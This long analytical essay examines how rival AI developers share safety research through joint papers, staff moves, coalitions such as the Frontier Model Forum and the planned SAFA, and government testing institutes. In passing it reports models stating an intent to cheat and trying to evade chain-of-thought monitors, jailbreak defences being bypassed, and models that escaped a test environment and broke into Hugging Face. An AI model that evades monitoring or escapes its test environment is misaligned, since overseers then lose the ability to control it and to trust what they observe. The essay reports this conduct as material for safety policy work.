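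Co-authorship is better evidence than citations that people worked together, so *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses it. To get a network dense enough to analyse, the study dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people, or 22% of the total. A study of rival companies that did the same would leave out any executive whose only paper was a position paper. Co-authorship also doesn't show who contributed what.

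Researchers who change jobs can bring knowledge that no paper contains, such as which experiments failed. Economists follow researchers from one employer to the next and check whether the new employer starts working on the old one's subjects. This method misses people who don't publish, and it can't easily separate what a new employee brought from what the company could have read in published work.

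### Counts of safety papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. It counted technical research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents, and excluded work on systems already in use. Of these papers, 31 were about improving human feedback in training, 19 were about interpretability, and none was about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

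The count is rough. A coding error left some papers out of the first version, and the corrected version was still incomplete. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy wrote that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers.

The method also hides joint work. Delaney and colleagues included a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author gave one of the companies as an affiliation. A paper with a first author from Google DeepMind and two co-authors from OpenAI would therefore count towards Google DeepMind's total.

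Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, started from 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by six US universities and five companies, the same three plus Meta and Microsoft. They found 255 company papers on safety and reliability, a broader category that includes problems with systems already in use. Comparing this count with the earlier 80 doesn't measure growth, because the later study covers more companies, years and subjects. It also reuses part of the earlier study's data.

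A more recent count covers the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. An AI model read each title and abstract and classed 2,328 papers as safety research, excluding work on fairness and ordinary reliability. Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 of these papers, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51. Google DeepMind researchers were first authors on only 42 of their 107, so a count by first author would miss more than half of the papers the company contributed to.

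Even these figures don't give the share of joint papers. The three companies' totals would be the same whether none of the papers had authors from two of the companies or as many as 116 did. The underlying data record each paper's affiliations, so somebody could calculate the share.

A count of joint papers would need a benchmark, since small companies will rarely appear on the same paper even if they are willing to work together. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) compares collaboration between universities and industry with the rate expected if authors teamed up without regard to where they worked. About 15% to 25% of AI preprints had authors from both, typically less than half the expected rate.

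The same method would work for rivals. Suppose companies A and B each employ 10% of the authors in a field, and every paper has four authors. If authors teamed up at random, the share of papers with authors from both companies would be

1 − 2(0.9⁴) + 0.8⁴ = 9.7%

If the actual share were 2%, researchers at A and B would be working together about a fifth as often as chance predicts.

### The paper on monitoring reasoning

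*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) has 41 authors, 24 of whom worked at five competing developers: 11 at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one each at Meta and Amazon. The two lead authors came from UK AISI and Apollo Research. The three senior authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, one from each. The paper would count for none of the companies under Delaney and colleagues' first-author rule.

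The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out, which another program can check for signs of misbehaviour. Nearly all leading models use the transformer design, in which a long series of reasoning steps has to pass through this text because information has no other way back from later layers to earlier ones. A model that needs long planning to do something dangerous should therefore leave part of the plan in writing, though people may not be able to understand it. This safeguard could disappear if developers train models to make their reasoning look acceptable, or adopt designs that reason in numbers instead of words.

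Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers create tests of how well their models' reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They report no new experiments, and much of their evidence comes from studies that companies ran separately, which any rival could read without joining the paper. An OpenAI team found that models often state openly that they intend to cheat. A Google DeepMind team found that models struggle to evade a monitor when a task forces them to reason in writing. An Anthropic team found that written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced the answer.

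The joint paper may still have made it easier for people inside each company to argue against training a model's reasoning to look good. A developer that avoids such training may give up some performance, but it loses less ground if its rivals follow the same recommendation. However, the paper expressed its authors' personal views and did not commit their employers to anything. That same summer, OpenAI kept its models' reasoning from Anthropic's testers, so its support for monitoring did not extend to letting a competitor do it.

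### The paper on an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and compressed years of progress into months or less. Four had a company affiliation: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Anton Korinek, who listed both Anthropic and the University of Virginia. None of the 22 came from Google DeepMind. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

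Printed affiliations can be incomplete. The paper lists only the University of California, Berkeley, for Dawn Song, but the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, describes her as a vice-president at Meta. If that is right, the paper has authors from four Frontier Model Forum companies instead of three.

Most of the paper reviews published evidence and proposes policies, but its supplement contains two calculations. One estimates how much research OpenAI's computers could do if AI systems became as good as human experts without costing more to run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher one day. OpenAI's daily output would therefore be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

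The other calculation estimates how quickly progress would accelerate once AI systems did all the work. Better software now doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. On the paper's central estimates, each further doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so progress would be more than ten times faster after about 17 months. The paper's estimates come from three areas of AI research, and in two of them the margin of error includes the possibility of no acceleration.

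Neither calculation needed private company data. Chan and colleagues write that a better estimate would require knowing how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and that much of the data policymakers need exists only inside the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each employed at least one of the co-authors, but the paper doesn't include these figures. Chan and colleagues instead suggest that governments consider making companies report them. People writing in a personal capacity could hardly publish their employers' budgets. Their co-authorship therefore shows agreement about a danger, and perhaps some influence inside their companies, but not an exchange of research results.

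### When rivals do share experiments

Rivals have also run joint experiments. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind together published an early study of training AI systems on people's comparisons of their behaviour, a kind of training that has since become standard across the industry. Neither organisation sold a chatbot then, so they gave up much less commercial advantage by publishing the method than they would today.

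A more recent example is *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Close competitors ran this experiment together, but it tested defences that were already public and did not require any company to reveal how it trains its models.

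Four papers are too few to show what joint safety papers usually contain, especially since two are well known because of who signed them. But they fit the prediction that rivals share tests and basic findings more readily than methods that improve their products. Only the 2017 paper gave competitors a valuable training method, and it predates the commercial race.

### Co-authorship is not spillover

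The spillover rate β between two companies can be high or low regardless of how often they write papers together. The invented example below has three pairs of companies. Each company produces 40 equally valuable safety results a year, and a rival can make full use of any result that reaches it.

| | A and B | C and D | E and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint papers a year | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Results that each company publishes in usable detail | 2 | 24 | 0 |
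| Unpublished results that reach the rival through staff moves | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Spillover rate (β) | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Researchers at A and B write a joint paper every month, which makes the two companies look the most cooperative, but the papers contain only recommendations, so 95% of each company's results stay private. C and D never write together but share 12 times as much. E and F have no joint papers either, although a quarter of each company's results reach the other.

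Real spillovers are harder to calculate because results differ in value and companies differ in how well they can use them. Still, most of what the companies have learned from each other about monitoring reasoning probably resembles the case of C and D. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published their own experiments before the joint paper came out.

Some of the knowledge that rivals share comes from third parties. Google, Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford produce the most AI safety articles worldwide, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's analysis *Still a drop in the bucket*. If OpenAI and Anthropic start using the same technique, both may have taken it from a university.

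### Researchers who change employers

The joint paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* cites work by several researchers who moved between AI companies. Jan Leike and John Schulman helped write a 2023 OpenAI paper on checking each step of a model's reasoning, then a 2025 Anthropic paper on whether such reasoning can be trusted. By July 2025 Schulman had moved to Thinking Machines, another AI developer, and he endorsed the joint paper as a researcher there. Vlad Mikulik, one of the joint paper's senior authors, is listed as an Anthropic employee. A Vladimir Mikulik, probably the same person, helped write a Google DeepMind safety report from April 2025.

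Leike's work also shows how hard it is to measure what knowledge a researcher brings to a new employer. At OpenAI in 2023, he worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. In April 2026, by then at Anthropic, he co-wrote a paper in which AI systems worked on the same problem. Chan and colleagues cite it as a case where AI beat human experts. Anthropic may have taken up the subject because of what Leike knew, but OpenAI had published its 2023 results, so Anthropic could have taken it up without him.

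Joint papers can also result when researchers change employers. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, had left Google DeepMind for Anthropic earlier in 2025, and several of his co-authors still worked at Google DeepMind. A paper that looks like cooperation between companies may therefore come from former colleagues continuing to work together.

Companies have limited control over the knowledge researchers take to a rival. California law makes most non-compete agreements void, so a researcher can leave OpenAI for Anthropic without a waiting period. Trade-secret law forbids researchers from taking documents, but it doesn't forbid them from remembering that an approach failed. Staff moves also differ from deliberate cooperation because the researcher may know as much about making models more capable as about making them safe. Nobody seems to have counted moves between the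 companies' safety teams, so we don't know how much knowledge spreads this way.

Fellowships create similar links early in a career. MATS, a research programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, has had mentors from several rival companies and from non-profits. It led 48 of the safety papers in the conference count, more than any AI company, although the counting method tended to credit such programmes over companies. A fellow who works with a Google DeepMind mentor and then joins Anthropic brings along skills and contacts, and fellows in the same group can share what they learn. Companies can accept this more easily than sharing internal work because fellows usually do research meant for publication.

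### Is publication becoming more restricted?

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might keep safety research private. The research may help competitors build better models or help attackers get around a safeguard, or its authors may not want to spend time writing it up. The first reason should matter more as competition increases.

Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, and had already reached 999 in 2026 before NeurIPS, so the totals don't show a general retreat. But most of that growth came from researchers outside the established safety organisations, so it could hide a fall at the companies. In the data that Strauss and colleagues collected up to March 2025, Google DeepMind's output fell the most of any company's. Because databases can take months to add new papers, a fall near the end of such a series may partly reflect papers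 not yet added.

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* estimated the share of three companies' published research that was about safety, using 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind, up to 2025. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. But a commenter pointed out that the analysis missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many of its safety posts.

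The safety share of a company's publications is a poor measure of its secrecy. Suppose a company publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others one year, then 20 safety papers and only 20 others the next because it keeps the remaining 60 private. The safety share rises from 20% to 50%, although the company has published no more safety research and has become much more secretive. Another commenter on Finke's analysis wrote that leading developers rarely publish research that improves their best models, but many still publish commercially useful safety work. If so, the companies are more open than the prediction about content implies, at least for safety methods that customers value.

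The most direct sign of restriction is an anecdote from Finke, who writes that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind seem to have more difficulty than others getting resources or permission to publish. Companies could settle the question by reporting how many safety papers their researchers submit for internal approval each year, how many they block, and how long the rest take to be approved.

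## Who has joined the safety coalitions, and who has stayed out?

The leading American developers belong to several safety groups at once, while xAI belongs to few and Chinese developers to hardly any. The groups range from a standards body planned by three companies, to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), run by six, to an alliance for open security tools with more than 120 member organisations. Economic models of coalitions help explain why almost every developer will sign a pledge that requires little, and why groups that require more stay small. They are less useful for explaining why a particular company stays out.

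### The membership record

| Group | Start | First corporate members | Later changes | Notable developers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | September 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft | Apple and OpenAI joined in 2017, Baidu in 2018; Baidu left in 2020 | Baidu |
| FMF | 26 July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024 | xAI, all Chinese developers |
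| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, including all six FMF members, xAI and China's Zhipu | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia signed later | DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | 27 July 2026 | About two dozen, including Adobe and Cloudflare | More than 120 members by 4 August 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning it | No confirmed launch by early December 2026 | Meta |
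| Paris call | 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | The Dutch government's list of 10 November omits Sakana AI | Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI |

The Partnership on AI has the broadest remit. Universities and campaign groups belong to it alongside companies, and it deals with fairness and jobs as well as dangerous models. It also has the clearest record of exits. Baidu, its first Chinese member, left in 2020, reportedly over the cost of membership, as tension between China and the US grew. The digital rights group Access Now resigned that October because it saw no sign that the Partnership had changed how its corporate members behaved. No company appears to have left the FMF or withdrawn from the Seoul commitments.

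Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum one day before the Seoul summit opened, and the Forum's list of announcements shows no new member in the two years that followed. At the summit, companies promised to publish frameworks that set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't keep within those limits. Three Chinese developers eventually signed, so American and Chinese companies have made at least one safety pledge in common, though no one could enforce it. In March 2025, a month after the deadline for publishing the frameworks, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published theirs.

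The Paris call is broader. Under the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down even during training. All signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The promise to support independent evaluation is weaker. It applies where "appropriate" and must be consistent with existing practices, so a company that admits few outside testers could argue that it already complies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and reports that the French group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

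Governments have published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names ten companies and six countries. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company, without explanation. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also differs from the Canadian text by including verification among the areas that need immediate results. The declaration remains open to new signatories, so some of these differences may reflect updates.

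Only half of the FMF's members signed the Paris call. Amazon, Google and Meta did not, and none of the three appears to have given a reason. The US government also stayed out, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had both signed the White House accord and may have preferred to deal with Washington. The accord didn't prevent a company from joining the Paris call, however, since OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed the accord, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

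### What makes a coalition stable

Economists call the two conditions for a stable coalition internal stability (no member gains by leaving) and external stability (no outsider gains by joining). Let m(k) be what each member earns in a group of k firms, and o(k) what each outsider earns. The group is stable if

m(k) ≥ o(k − 1) and o(k) ≥ m(k + 1)

Suppose an industry has six firms. Each can contribute to safety research at a cost of 1, and every contribution is worth 0.4 to each of the six firms, including the one that made it. A firm acting alone would pay 1 to get 0.4, so it contributes nothing. A group decides together and contributes only if its members come out ahead. With k contributors,

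m(k) = 0.4k − 1 and o(k) = 0.4k

Two contributors would each lose 0.2, so a group needs at least three members to be worth forming.

| Contributors | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | A member that left would earn | All six firms together earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | – | 2.0 | 8.4 |

Three is the only stable number of contributors. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop contributing, and the firm that left earns nothing instead of 0.2. A fourth firm would earn 0.6 by joining, less than the 1.2 it earns as an outsider. In any larger group, each member would earn more by leaving while the others stay. The industry therefore earns 4.2 in total, half of what it would earn if every firm contributed.

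The group of three holds together only because each member believes the other two would stop if it left. If they would carry on anyway, for example because they had publicly promised to, a member could leave and earn 0.8.

Starting a group is difficult too. When nobody contributes, a firm gains nothing by being the first or second to volunteer, so the industry can stay in that position until at least three firms start together. Rivals may therefore need to announce a group jointly, as the FMF's four founders did.

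### When a group can keep outsiders out

If only members can use the research, outsiders earn nothing. A fourth firm gains 0.6 by joining the original three, a fifth gains 1.0 and a sixth gains 1.4. No firm gains by leaving, so all six contribute and earn 1.4 each.

Outsiders get some of the benefits of most groups. If they receive a share s of what members get from the research, a firm that left the full group of six would earn 2.0s instead of 1.4, so full cooperation is stable as long as s is no more than 0.7. But a group of three is also stable if s is at least 0.5, because an outsider then earns at least the 0.6 it would earn by joining. At s = 0.6, a group that starts with three members can therefore stay at three, even though a group of six would also be stable and would leave every firm better off.

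In this example, members welcome every newcomer because its contribution is worth 0.4 to each of them. If the shared research also made the newcomer a stronger competitor and reduced each existing member's profit by 0.5, they would turn the newcomer away, even though it wanted to pay its share.

Bloch (1995) studied this problem with firms that form associations to lower their costs and then compete for customers. In his model, a firm's cost per unit falls by the same amount for every firm in its association. If the market has n firms, a firm's output rises with

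(n + 1)a − S

where a is the number of firms in its own association and S is the sum of the squares of all the associations' sizes. The first part reflects the firm's own lower costs, and S reflects how much all the firms' costs have fallen. The table gives this score for a market of eight firms. A higher score means more output and more profit.

| Sizes of the associations | Score in the larger association | Score in the smaller association |
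|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | – |
| 7 and 1 | 13 | −41 |
| 6 and 2 | 14 | −22 |
| 5 and 3 | 11 | −7 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |

Six firms do best by excluding the other two. Those two then form a second association, because each would score −29 if both stayed single. Bloch found that firms generally split into two unequal associations, and that the larger contains about three-quarters of the industry.

This outcome depends on exclusive membership. Under open membership, the two outsiders would join the six, raising their own scores from −22 to 8 and lowering the original six's scores from 14 to 8. Yi and Shin (2000) also showed that the entry rule affects which research coalitions form when findings can spill over. The rule makes no difference in the example with six firms and free access to the research, because the outsiders there don't want to join.

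Poyago-Theotoky (1995) considered a single research joint venture whose members share everything with each other while some of their findings leak to outsiders. If the members choose the size that earns each of them the most, the venture is usually smaller than would be best for society. A group can therefore be too small because outsiders prefer to free-ride or because members keep them out. The membership list looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of who applied and who was refused.

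### Cheap pledges and costly membership

In the example with six firms, a contribution that costs less than 0.4 is worth making alone, and every firm makes it. Signing the Seoul commitments was similar. A company received goodwill from governments and faced no penalty for breaking its promise, so it is unsurprising that 20 signed, including fierce rivals. The free-riding came afterwards, when companies had to do the harder work of publishing a framework. Eight of the 20 had not done so by March 2025.

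This complicates the prediction that capable developers will stay out of groups whose results anyone can use. Anyone can read the safety frameworks, yet nearly every leading American developer signed. The Paris call fits the prediction a little better, since Google, Meta and Amazon will be able to use its public repository without contributing to it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could have done the same and still signed, and BetaKit notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. When signing commits a company to so little, its refusal to sign is weak evidence of free-riding and may instead reflect politics.

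The FMF is a better test because members pay dues and receive some benefits that outsiders don't, such as warnings about threats. Six of the seven leading American companies belong to it, which fits the prediction that capable developers are less likely to stay out of a group that reserves benefits for members. The exception, xAI, signed in Seoul, so it doesn't reject joint safety pledges altogether.

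Applicants to the Frontier Model Forum must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society. They must also show that they support outside evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. xAI, which is not a member, may not meet these conditions, or it may never have applied. Elon Musk has sued OpenAI, whose representative sits on the forum's board. xAI can benefit from some of the forum's work without joining, because the forum's issue briefs are free. Neither xAI nor the forum appears to have explained xAI's absence, so both free-riding and exclusion remain possible.

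Whether Bloch's model fits the FMF's size depends on which companies count as competitors. If the industry consists of the FMF's six members and xAI, the model predicts a larger association of five or six firms, which is consistent with the FMF. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are also included, making ten firms, it predicts eight.

No Chinese developer belongs to the FMF, and exclusion is a more plausible explanation for their absence than for xAI's. American members have used the FMF to exchange information about Chinese companies that copy their models, and admitting those companies would show them how to avoid detection. Chinese developers don't appear to reject safety commitments in general. MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments well before Anthropic accused it of distilling Claude, and in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments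 through their own industry alliance. The American and Chinese groups resemble Bloch's rival associations, although governments have helped to separate them.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance began shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat then helped draft the alliance's first major proposal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The members also include banks and other large users of software, such as Capital One and Visa.

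The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would let organisations report misbehaving AI agents and narrowly avoided accidents in confidence. The alliance would study each report, warn those affected and point out mistakes its members kept making. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, published the proposal for comment in August.

SAFE would fill a gap in the FMF's agreement on warnings, which doesn't clearly cover mistakes in a developer's own test procedures. If a company found that a supposedly isolated test was connected to the internet, but disconnected it before the model did any harm, it could report the near miss under SAFE so that other members could check their own tests. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all disclosed test failures in 2026, had not joined by early August, so SAFE's members would not have learned about such a mistake from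 three of the developers most likely to make it.

The alliance also has members give away code, and its size fits the theory about contributions that require members to give up little. Microsoft contributed PyRIT, a toolkit for finding weaknesses in AI systems, and Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in a program. Both companies had already made these tools public, so they gave up little by contributing them. Nonmembers can use the code too, which gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google little reason to join for it. A confidential incident exchange could be more attractive if it kept its most useful findings for members.

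The FMF and the alliance also resemble Bloch's two unequal associations, except that Amazon and Microsoft belong to both, while each firm in Bloch's model belongs to only one. The alliance has more members, but the FMF has most of the strongest developers. Bloch's model can't be used to decide which of these measures matters, because it assumes identical firms. Microsoft and Amazon have a reason to join both groups because they sell cloud computing to customers who use open models as well as to those who use Claude or ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their own closed models, so they have less to gain from making open ones easier to use safely.

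### The plan for SAFA

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds to supervise American brokerage firms.

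The three companies first wanted federal oversight for the new body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

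By late September, the working group had given SAFA four main tasks, according to 李:

- Support outside testing of models before release.
- Set rules for reporting safety and security incidents.
- Spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made.
- Certify independent auditors.

The third task would address the weakness in the Seoul commitments, which is that a company that has promised to control a model's risks can currently decide for itself whether it has done enough. A common standard would allow an auditor to check the company's judgment.

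The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also run its own tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. If SAFA repeated CAISI's tests, a developer would pay twice for the same information. If SAFA took over the testing, developers would fund the only body that judged their models before release.

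The people considered for senior posts included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Nobody had yet formally approached some of the candidates. A well-known outsider might make SAFA look more independent, but the companies would still fund it.

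SAFA's scope is the most disputed part of the plan. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need testing. The working group didn't expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or most open-model developers, though later rounds could if their models became capable enough. The group hadn't settled who could join SAFA, so a developer could be bound by standards it had no part in writing. Some people in the industry fear this would create a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models.

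Rivals have objected in public. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Eight weeks later, Cohere signed the Paris call on the same terms as two of the companies planning SAFA, which suggests that he objected to those companies controlling the guardrails rather than to cooperating with them on safety.

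Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta has a seat on the FMF's board, so it can at least argue against a proposed FMF standard before it is published. It would have no seat at SAFA if it stayed out. Huang made a more basic complaint, calling warnings that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific.

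The coalition models help explain why three companies might create a new body when they already belong to the FMF. A smaller group can agree to stricter testing without persuading Meta, which opposes the plan. But if stricter tests delay the three companies' releases and make AI safer for everyone, Meta benefits without accepting the delay. The founders could reduce this advantage by getting customers to look for SAFA's certificate. That would turn part of SAFA's work into a club good, but also strengthen the fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry.

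FINRA avoids free-riding because American law requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it. It can expel a member, which then loses the right to do that business. In the six-firm example, such a rule would make all six firms contribute, and each would get 1.4. A private SAFA couldn't force a developer to join or stop it from releasing a model, and Stan notes that reports of the plan describe no enforcement powers.

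On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the same point about his own proposals for slowing frontier development: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints the Axios article that quotes him, found no new laws or real enforcement 11 weeks after he first called for oversight. The article describes the White House accord and the companies' latest appeals but doesn't mention SAFA. One news aggregator says SAFA has formally launched, but none of its three planned founders appears to have announced this, and no major outlet seems to have confirmed it. As of early December 2026, SAFA is best treated as a plan whose membership rules are undecided.

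## What do government institutes pass between the companies?

Government institutes in the US and the UK test models from several competing developers, so their staff can compare systems that the companies don't show each other before release. The institutes pass on test scores, testing software and general advice, and the UK institute also runs a research fund that some of the rivals pay into. They share the details of a model's weaknesses mainly with the company that built it.

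### Why an intermediary can help

OpenAI and Anthropic needed only one agreement to test each other's models in 2025. If six companies did the same, every pair would need its own. With n companies, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

which is 15 for six companies. If all six deal with one institute instead, they need six agreements. A seventh company would add six agreements to the first system and one to the second.

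An institute can also save developers from each building the same test. It can set up one simulated office network for models to attack and run every model on it, with the same instructions and time limit. In the 2025 exchange, by contrast, each company used many tests it had developed on its own models, which made the scores hard to compare.

The institute doesn't sell a competing model, so it has no commercial use for what it learns. It can tell one company about a weakness it found in another's model without naming the other company, though the recipient may guess because there are so few developers. Suppose its testers find 20 jailbreaks that work on company A's model. They try all 20 on company B's model, find that ten work there too, and report those ten to B. Half of what the tests on A uncovered has then reached B, so β is 0.5 for that work. If the testers had reported only to A,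 β would have been 0. Neither institute appears to publish how often it passes on findings this way.

But relying on one institute means that every comparison stops if it loses its access or its budget. With 15 two-party agreements, a dispute that ends one leaves the other 14 in place.

### The agreements from 2024 to 2026

The US institute began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

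On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These also cover models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers need such versions to find out what a model could do for an attacker who got past its safeguards. xAI doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), so its agreement lets CAISI compare its models with those of companies that don't exchange warnings with xAI.

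UK AISI, founded in November 2023, also relies on voluntary agreements. In 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic didn't let it test Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. Anthropic said no organisation outside the US had access to that model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico reported the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

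*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports, citing the Telegraph, that the White House reversed its position in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list the others, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) quotes him telling reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

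The testing agreements appear to be unpublished, so the institutes' practice is the best guide to what they may reveal. In late 2024 they published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI still publishes detailed results for named models. CAISI had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026, when Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That month the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, but it had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, rivals that don't take part in the tests can't learn much from the common method.

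### One test for several companies' models

UK AISI's cyber ranges come closest to a common test. A range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-stage attack on a small, weakly defended company, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second.

On a separate set of difficult hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. The 2.8-point gap is weak evidence that one model is better. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the similar results led UK AISI to suggest that recent gains in hacking ability were not limited to one family of models. Neither company could have established that by testing only its own models.

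The institute can also test models from developers that have signed no agreement with it, provided anyone can download the models. UK AISI found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison doesn't show whether open models will match the later jumps in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

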